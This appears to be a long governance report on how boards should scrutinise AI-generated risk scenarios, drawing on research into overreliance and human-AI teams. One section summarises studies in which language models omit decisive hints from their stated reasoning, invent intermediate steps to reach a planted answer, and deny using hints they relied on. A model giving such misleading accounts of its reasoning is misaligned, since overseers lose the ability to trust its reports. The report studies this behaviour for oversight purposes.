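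The UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards of many listed companies to declare whether their material controls were effective at the end of the financial year, and to describe any that weren't. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most companies will make their first declaration in 2027. A company that doesn't comply has to explain why. The controls can be operational as well as financial, and each board decides which ones are material. If the invented manufacturer were listed and relied on scenarios to set its credit line, its board could reasonably count the independent check of those scenarios as a material control. The board would then have to find out whether anyone had carried out the check.

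### Specialists who miss the fault or lose the argument

JPMorgan had plenty of specialists in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6bn on credit derivatives. According to the bank's 2013 report on the losses, a team of model reviewers had approved a new way of calculating the traders' value-at-risk, which roughly halved the reported risk. Somebody had to copy data by hand into the spreadsheets used for the calculation, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the business would automate it, which it never did.

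This happened the year after SR 11-7 came out. The reviewers had expertise and were formally independent, but they were under pressure from traders who had breached their risk limit and wanted the new model. The reviewers recorded a valid criticism, but it had no effect. A board that asked only whether independent specialists had reviewed the model would have been told, truthfully, that they had.

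Specialists can also agree with management because they share its assumptions. A reviewer trained in the same methods and given the same records may test the formula correctly without thinking to ask about the supermarkets. SR 26-2 addresses part of this problem by asking banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on common assumptions or data, but a specialist has to notice an assumption before counting the models that depend on it.

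Many companies have no specialist to ask. A food manufacturer is unlikely to employ a model tester, and hiring one to examine a one-line formula wouldn't be justified. Supporters of the view can answer that the Federal Reserve judges a review by its rigour, not by the reviewer's place on the organisation chart, and allows banks to use outsiders under proper oversight. For the gas paper, the engineer from another site could examine the lost days and an accountant from outside the finance team could examine the spreadsheet. A day's work each would be a good start. Somebody who understands how the wording of the prompt affected the severity would be harder to find, but a non-specialist could run the prompt again without the word "severe".

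The hardest objection to this view is that directors turn to specialists because they can't judge the model, and may be unable to judge the specialists for the same reason. They can't tell from a signed form whether the review was thorough or empty.

### Finding out whether a review changed anything

Directors can learn a good deal from what happened to the paper, even if they can't follow the technical argument. Suppose the engineer adds eight days to repair cracked ovens, and a sales manager she consulted adds £4m for lost customers. The invented manufacturer's loss rises to

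(38 × £0.4m) + £4.5m + £4m = £23.7m,

and the headroom shrinks to £1.3m. The committee could discover this with a few questions.

| Question | Worrying answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the loss before the review, and what is it now? | "£16.5m both times" | "It was £16.5m and is now £23.7m" |
| What did the reviewer look at besides the paper? | "The paper was very complete" | "Oven repair records and two supermarket contracts" |
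| Which of her objections did management reject? | "There weren't any" | "She wanted 45 days, and we can show you why we used 38" |
| Could she have stopped the paper? | "Her role was advisory" | "Yes, and she sent it back once" |
| What did she ask for that nobody has done yet? | "We'd have to check" | "A test of the back-up boiler, due in March" |

The last question is the one that might have helped at JPMorgan.

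A thorough review may change nothing, because sometimes the original figure is right. The reviewer's record over many papers is better evidence. If a competent reviewer would find something worth changing in one paper out of ten, the chance of 20 papers in a row passing unchanged is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For 40 papers it is 1.5%. A committee that has never seen a reviewer change a number therefore has reason to suspect that either its papers are unusually good or its reviews are weak.

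Reviewers who know the committee counts their changes can make trivial ones, so directors should count only those that changed a figure or a recommendation. Directors can also speak to the reviewer without management present, as audit committees commonly do with the company's auditors. The engineer may say in private that she thought 45 days was right and gave way because the paper was due.

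## Whether explanations are true and help non-specialists catch errors

A committee can ask a language model for its reasons as easily as it can ask an engineer. The case for giving directors these explanations depends on whether they state the model's real reasons and whether directors who read them catch more mistakes than directors who don't. Researchers have tested both, mostly with quiz questions and small online tasks. The results are discouraging on the first and mixed on the second.

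### How to test a stated reason

Researchers can seldom observe how a language model reached an answer, so they change the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions the change. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question with B. The researchers ask again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the remark about the professor very probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering. If that reasoning discusses only the chemistry and never mentions the professor, it omits the probable reason the answer changed.

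The score counts only the answers that switched:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of them, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, often chose that letter for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, according to a later account in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail.

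Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether two models trained to reason at length before answering would mention hints that changed their answers. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a director shouldn't take a long rationale as a sign of honesty.

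### Results on newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. On average, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size didn't explain the difference.

How often the models mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned it 79.4% of the time when the prompt claimed that the answer came from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 53.9% of the time when it gave a professor's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt claimed that the model itself had chosen that answer before. A risk analyst's prompt is much more likely to include last year's figure or "The finance director expects about 20 days" than a claim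 about a stolen answer key.

These averages look better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of "mentioning" explain the gap. A second way of scoring Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A director should be somewhat suspicious if a supplier quotes a single faithfulness percentage for its model.

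Directors have a further problem because they normally read the model's answer and not its reasoning. Young searched both for words connected with the hint, a cruder method than the main test, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that suppliers of the leading commercial models also tend to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. After a risk manager has shortened the answer for the committee, it may contain little of what the reasoning disclosed.

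In the most recent test, *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) examined final answers. They gave eleven leading commercial models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to finish with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as decisive if the model gave the suggested answer at most once in those four attempts.

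| Model | Named the suggestion when it was decisive | Named it when it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

The last column matters because a model that credits everything is as uninformative as one that credits nothing. GPT-5 mini came close to crediting everything. Nine of the eleven models named a decisive suggestion in 31% of cases or fewer.

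In the same study, wrong suggestions changed the models' answers only 0.6% to 5.9% of the time on trivia questions, and up to 11.8% of the time on questions about common misconceptions. However, those questions have known answers, so a model that has learned them has a basis for keeping its answer. Nobody knows how many days a factory will lose to a future gas shortage, and in Soleimani's experiment the model returned roughly the severity requested in the prompt.

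Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on examples in which the final line correctly stated whether the suggestion had mattered. The model's accuracy on this point, averaged equally over cases where the suggestion did and didn't matter, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.50. Training a model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning did not improve accuracy in the final answer, which stayed at 0.50. Even for the improved models, Zhou and colleagues advise users in high-stakes settings to rerun the question without each piece of information instead of relying on the model's statement.

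### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Any explanation leaves things out, but what it includes can still be true. A person explaining why she bought a house, for example, may not mention that it was sunny on the day she saw it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They don't ask for a record of every internal step, but they do want an explanation to include the factors that made the difference.

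Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a remembered pattern for sums of about that size with a more exact calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate figure that would lead there.

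A risk committee has most reason to worry about the second case, because the written steps looked like a calculation but the model had chosen them to reach a number already in the prompt.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so. Asking a model whether it used a hint doesn't solve the problem either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models denied seeing any hint while giving answers that depended on it.

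The evidence shows that we can't assume a model's stated reason is a record of what produced its answer. It doesn't show that stated reasons are usually false, and how often they are false varies too much between models and methods to give a general figure. Researchers often make the mistake of treating stated reasons as such a record. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked.

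### The reason behind the 30 days

If the model justifies the invented manufacturer's 30 days by saying that pipeline repairs take about a month, the pipeline operator can confirm the fact about repairs, but not that it produced the figure. To see how openly the tool reports what moves its figures, the company can plant a hint of its own. The analyst runs the original prompt ten times, then adds "a colleague thinks it would be about 45 days" and runs it ten times more. Suppose the average rises from 30 days to 44. The loss becomes

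(44 × £0.4m) + £4.5m = £22.1m,

which is £5.6m more than before, on the strength of a remark that nobody checked. The analyst then reads the ten new rationales. If nine of them cite long pipeline repairs and only one mentions the colleague, the committee has learned how much to trust this tool's account of itself. The test takes 20 requests, and the company needs to repeat it only when the supplier updates the model or the analyst changes the way the prompt is written.

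The published tests all used questions with short answers rather than scenarios. Zhou and colleagues name open-ended answers as a natural next step. A two-page scenario has many more places for an influence to go unmentioned, so there is little reason to expect a better result.

### Early experiments on whether explanations help

A true explanation could still fail to help its reader. The main concern for a committee is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Four experiments that predate current language models shaped what researchers think about overreliance.

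*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, which used either two features, such as floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, including the weight given to each feature, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

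People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. The last two apartments in the test unusually had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting those prices than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, and two further experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. These results count against Rudin's advice to use models that people can read, but they don't refute it, because her engineers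 knew the subject and had time to study their models. The results do suggest that giving directors a readable formula is not enough.

Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could in principle correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were favourable and answered logic questions. Explanations made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The teams did better than the person or the AI alone, but they did no better with explanations than when the AI showed only its answer and how confident it was.

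In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants judged the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These arrangements reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. A chair who proposes that directors make private estimates before a meeting should expect a similar reaction.

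The most encouraging result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), in which 731 people across five studies solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. An explanation that highlighted the route reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the highlighted route was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers paid more. Overreliance therefore seems to depend on whether people think checking is worth the effort, and not only on laziness.

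### Experiments with language models

Language models produce explanations that are much easier to read than a list of weights. When Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such explanations on general-knowledge questions in 2025, they found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (2026), sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Visible inconsistencies in the model's text also made people more cautious.

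Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 school leavers online, 25 for each version, and gave each eight difficult mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem, which is roughly a non-technical director's position. The AI answered four of the eight problems incorrectly, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

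| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. The table supports a weaker claim. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept more correct answers but did not change how many wrong answers they accepted. One-sided arguments led them to accept more of both. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each row includes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a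 seven-point gap between two groups of that size could easily be chance. Even with arguments on both sides, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. Yet a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been describing how the first one worked. Sharma and colleagues, whose 2024 study Palod and colleagues cite, likewise found that people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw each on its own. A director may therefore feel that they understand the model because an explanation is well written, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

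In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive writing makes this worse. They asked 320 online participants to predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

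None of the explanations made people more accurate. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people noticed that it was trying to persuade them. A calm explanation, such as one that calls a risk "severe but manageable", therefore deserves as much scrutiny from a board as an alarming one.

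In a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A committee can face the same risk even when nobody intends to deceive it, because an analyst can ask a model to justify a figure without knowing that the figure is wrong.

Explanations did help in one recent experiment, so it would be wrong to tell directors that they never do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. They caught 27.5% of the AI's mistakes with the answer alone, and more with the explanation, though still fewer than half. Explanations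 written by experts helped much less, with participants getting 55.5% of the questions right.

### Explanations that let the reader check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, which would explain why some explanations help and most don't. Finding the way out of a maze may take a long time, but anybody can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall. When an AI highlights the words that made it call a film review favourable, the reader can't verify the answer from those words, because the review may contain them and still end by calling the film terrible.

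Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 tasks from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person with an AI did better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, the explanation gave people no way to check the answer, and Fok and Weld could not credit it with such an improvement in any of them. In the other five, the explanation did let people check the answer, and the team did better than either alone every time. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and someone who had not seen the results might have sorted a few of them differently.

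Later results test the theory more fairly. If it is right, sources should help more than explanations, and Kim and colleagues found that they did. A story about a student's family and study habits should not improve judgements about whether the student will pass, because readers can't verify that from the story, and in Marusich and colleagues' experiment it didn't. The LSAT result fits the theory less well. A logic question contains everything needed to check an answer, so a good explanation could well make checking easier. But Fok and Weld had put the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment among the tasks where explanations don't allow checking. Either the newer explanations were better, or it is hard to tell in advance for which tasks explanations will allow checking.

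The theory also doesn't account for attention. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' note about unusual apartments showed people where to look without giving them the right price. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by changing the order of events, without making the AI's advice easier to verify. Fok and Weld could reply that people in that experiment still didn't outperform the AI, and their table supports this. But a committee would still benefit from accepting fewer wrong figures, even if it never outperformed the AI. The evidence therefore suggests that a useful explanation has to be checkable and that someone has to be in a position to check it.

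If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less than the case for explanation assumes. They regard it as largely irrelevant to a single decision, where an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets the reader verify the answer. Faithfulness still matters for other purposes, such as finding out why a model keeps making the same mistake, so a specialist who tests the company's scenario tool needs it more than a director does.

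This theory is hard to apply to scenarios because nobody can verify a description of a future winter. But Fok and Weld treat checking as a matter of degree, and parts of a scenario paper are easy to check.

| Statement in the invented manufacturer's gas paper | Can a director check it? |
|---|---|
| Operating profit would fall to £23.5m | Yes, with a calculator |
| The ovens take five days to restart | Yes, by asking the plant manager |
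| Pipeline repairs take about a month | Mostly, if the paper cites past repairs |
| The government would ration gas for 25 days | Partly, from earlier shortages |
| The AI chose 30 days because of the repairs | Not by reading, only by running the prompt again |
| The shortage is "severe but plausible" | No |

A source for a figure may not be enough to judge it, as a variation on the maze example shows. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is closest. A highlighted path to one exit proves that the exit can be reached, but a reader would need the shortest paths to all three to know whether it was the closest. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture, and it applies well to risk figures. A single report of a factory that closed for 30 days shows that a 30-day closure is possible. To judge whether 30 days is a sensible planning figure, the invented committee would need to see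 the other closures as well, including the ones that lasted 60 days.

### From online participants to directors

Most participants in these studies worked alone at a screen for a few dollars. Palod and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on eight problems. Marusich and colleagues' participants made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, which no risk committee can do. Directors face one large decision, which they discuss with colleagues and make under legal duties, and they can send the board paper back.

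Some of these differences should help. If people check more when they have more to lose from a mistake, directors have more reason to check than someone playing for 25 cents. They also know things about the company that no online participant knew about apartments or mazes. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, compared with 46.7% for people who said they couldn't solve it. Overall accuracy ranged only from 53.8% to 60.4% across the different explanations. The groups are small and the familiar problems were probably easier, but it looks as though the reader's own knowledge made more difference than the kind of explanation. The plant manager's knowledge may therefore help the committee more than any text the model can write.

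Directors also work in conditions that make errors harder to catch than they were in the experiments. They have dozens of other pages to read the same evening, and checking a figure means contacting someone rather than tracing a line on the page. In several of the experiments, participants were told that their job was to judge whether the AI was right, whereas a board paper arrives with a recommendation from colleagues that is socially awkward to question. Directors cannot count on seniority or subject knowledge to protect them either. Fok and Weld's table includes tasks closer to professional work, such as detecting fraud and choosing treatment for sepsis, and explanations did not produce better joint decisions in those tasks.

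The finding that people accept wrong answers that come with good explanations probably applies to boards, since nothing about directors' circumstances makes fluent prose easier to resist. The exact percentages don't apply to boards. Rankings of explanation types don't either, because the differences between types were often small even among the people tested.

### An experiment with real committees

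Researchers could settle much of this by giving serving risk committees AI-generated scenario papers with planted errors. The errors need to be planted because a real scenario has no known correct answer, so nobody can tell whether a committee was right to accept it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) took the same approach with individuals, inserting misinformation into a chatbot's replies and measuring how much of it ended up in their work.

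Each committee would review several papers about a company it had time to get to know. The errors should differ in what it takes to find them:

- a total that doesn't follow from the figures beside it;
- a cited source that gives 50 days where the paper says 30;
- a formula that leaves out lost customers;
- a severity that is mild compared with past shortages listed in an appendix.

Some papers would contain no error, because a committee that rejects everything would otherwise get full marks.

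The committees would receive one of four versions: the scenario alone, the scenario with the AI's own reasons, the scenario with arguments for and against its main figures, or the scenario with sources and workings that directors can check. Half of the committees in each group would write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's. The researchers would record whether the committee found the error, whether it changed its decision as a result, how long it took, and how many sound figures it rejected. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separates spotting a wrong answer from getting it corrected, a distinction that would be worth making here too. For example, a director might sense that 30 days is too low but fail to persuade management to change it.

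The main obstacle is the number of directors. Suppose committees find 40% of errors with the scenario alone, and the researchers want a good chance (80%) of detecting a rise to 60% with one of the other versions. The usual formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

faulty papers for each version. With four faulty papers per committee, that is 24 committees. But a sharp committee will tend to do well on all four of its papers, so they don't count as four independent results. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the number needed rises by 60%, to 38 committees per version and 152 in total. At five directors each, that is 760 people with full diaries.

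The study would need considerably fewer committees if each one received all four versions, one on each paper and in a varying order, because each committee could then be compared with itself. A directors' institute could run the exercise during training, where participants already expect to work through a case. If committees given the AI's own reasons found no more errors than committees given the scenario alone, it would be hard to keep recommending such reasons as a safeguard for boards. If they found fewer, companies would have grounds for leaving the reasons out of the paper.

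## Whether a committee of non-specialists improves on the AI's result

Most people in the experiments on explanations worked alone, on questions with known answers. A board, however, wants to know whether its committee's review gives the company a better result than using the AI's paper unreviewed. A committee can do better with the AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, in which case the company would have been better off without the review. If this happens often, review makes decisions look supervised without improving them, which supports the officials who have questioned human review of AI.

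### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes the best-known experiment with business leaders. Managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the chip maker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and each privately forecast what the price would be a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to anyone. Everybody then made a second forecast.

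Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports the results.

| | Talked to peers | Consulted ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Down about $2.20 | Up about $5.11 |
| Accuracy after a month | Better than before | Worse than before |
| Forecasts given to the cent | Fewer | More |

About 300 people took part ("nearly 300" according to the article's summary, over 300 according to Çelebi). The two groups started with similar forecasts, and their revisions moved them $7.31 apart. Çelebi calls the peer groups' gain in accuracy significant but doesn't give the size of either group's change.

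Parra-Moyano and colleagues treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. This is a rough measure, because someone who copies a figure from a chatbot may copy the decimals too. They suggest that ChatGPT, which had no current market data, encouraged people to expect the past rise to continue, much as GPT-4o extended trends in the tests by Chen and colleagues. They also suggest that its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives, while people in the peer groups toned down extreme views to avoid looking naive. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment varied only whom people consulted, so it can't show which is right.

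The peer groups' caution may not carry over to scenarios. They toned down extreme views of Nvidia by forecasting a lower price, which turned out well, but a board that tones down an extreme view of a gas shortage assumes a shorter one. Directors of the invented manufacturer who don't want to look alarmist could talk each other down from 60 lost days to 30.

The finding about accuracy also depends heavily on Nvidia's final price. If both groups had begun with an average forecast of $130, the second forecasts would average $127.80 among people who talked to their peers and $135.11 among those who used ChatGPT. A final price of $125 would favour the peer group, and a final price of $140 would favour the ChatGPT group. Because the experiment covered only one share over one month, it is good evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic but weaker evidence that it made them worse forecasters.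 By contrast, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research, cites a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend consulting ChatGPT and then talking to peers, which is roughly what a risk committee does with an AI-generated scenario. The advice is sensible, but no group in their Nvidia experiment did both.

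### More considerations without better choices

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (*Strategy Science*, 2026), Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim tested whether a language model helps people predict which business will succeed. Their 348 online participants had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. Each person watched pitch videos for two real startups that had tried to raise money on Kickstarter, one selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charging and storage device for power sockets. They listed pros and cons for each and picked the one they expected to do better. The bottle had succeeded and the charging device had failed.

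Some participants could question a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per startup. The table shows how many picked the bottle.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per startup | 54% | 65% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across the two rows combined, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% without it. A gap that size could easily be chance with samples like these, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

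The chatbot changed how people saw the problem. Without a time limit, their lists covered an average of 9.4 kinds of consideration, such as costs, funding or market size, up from 4.1. The share of points about anything other than customers and marketing, such as operations or how easily a rival could copy the product, rose from 17% to 42%. Under time pressure, the average number of kinds rose only from 3.2 to 4.2. People with the chatbot also felt more overloaded, felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Those with both a chatbot and a deadline felt the most rushed.

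A committee may read this as a warning about long papers. If AI lets the invented manufacturer's analyst list nine causes of a gas shortage instead of four, directors will probably feel better prepared, but Kanis and colleagues found no sign that a broader list leads to a better choice. Their study was narrow, though. Participants all judged the same pair of startups and worked alone, and the chatbot had instructions to use only information from the videos, so it could add little that they hadn't already heard.

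### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is also how a risk committee works. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updated the work with an almost entirely new set of experiments, all on generative AI.

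Both reviews use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups. This puts results from different tasks on one scale. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

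On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work by hand. Still, the same pattern appears in two largely separate sets of experiments.

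The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite effects. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Individual studies show the same loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered 55% of questions correctly unaided and 71% after consulting a language model, but the model alone got 75%.

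The most relevant case for strategy is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, which tested predictions about 30 live Kickstarter ventures before anyone knew how much they would raise. Its measure, a rank correlation, is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guesswork. The best language model scored 0.74. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled judgements of 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67, lower than the model's score alone. The study calls this an "augmentation trap", in which a human check reintroduces errors into the AI's answer. However, the two rankings were combined by calculation, and the result might have been better if the investor had discussed the ventures with the model.

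The managers did better when judged on their top picks. The five ventures they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's five picks. They were good at spotting exceptional ventures, even though they ranked ordinary ones poorly. Risk committees also care most about extremes, but nobody has shown that a group that can spot big winners can also spot big losses.

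These models are already old, and newer ones have probably moved more tasks into the group where the AI does better alone. But people can still improve on the AI's result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom experiment managed a simulated shop's stock. An AI that combined a standard ordering formula with a language model scored 0.482 on a scale of profit. When people read its recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves, they scored 0.534. When they could only give the AI general guidance every few rounds, they scored 0.464, no better than the AI alone. People helped most where the AI had misinterpreted the situation, such as by failing to detect that a supplier's delivery would never arrive.

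### Knowing when to override

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues discusses two tasks from the same experiment that show why relative skill matters. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either real or fake, so overriding the AI either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. For every 100 reviews, people spoiled four more answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

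When a question has only two possible answers, overriding the AI improves the results only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. Someone who overrode this AI at random would correct a mistake 27% of the time, compared with 10% for an AI that was right 90% of the time. Reviewers of a more accurate AI therefore have to choose their overrides more carefully to avoid making the results worse.

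People can give an AI's answer too much weight or too little. The Nvidia forecasters seem to have given ChatGPT too much, whereas *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted an AI that was right. Seniority doesn't appear to protect against excessive trust. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of the managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees.

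When a committee changes a number, the size of the change may be a clue to whether it helps. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small manual adjustments to the computer's forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. One likely reason is that people make small changes on a feeling and large ones because they have relevant information. If the invented committee raises 30 lost days to 33 because 30 "feels a bit low", it adds £1.2m to the loss and probably no information. Raising the figure to 50 because the ovens cracked during the last shutdown would add a fact that was missing from the model.

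### What directors know and what they judge badly

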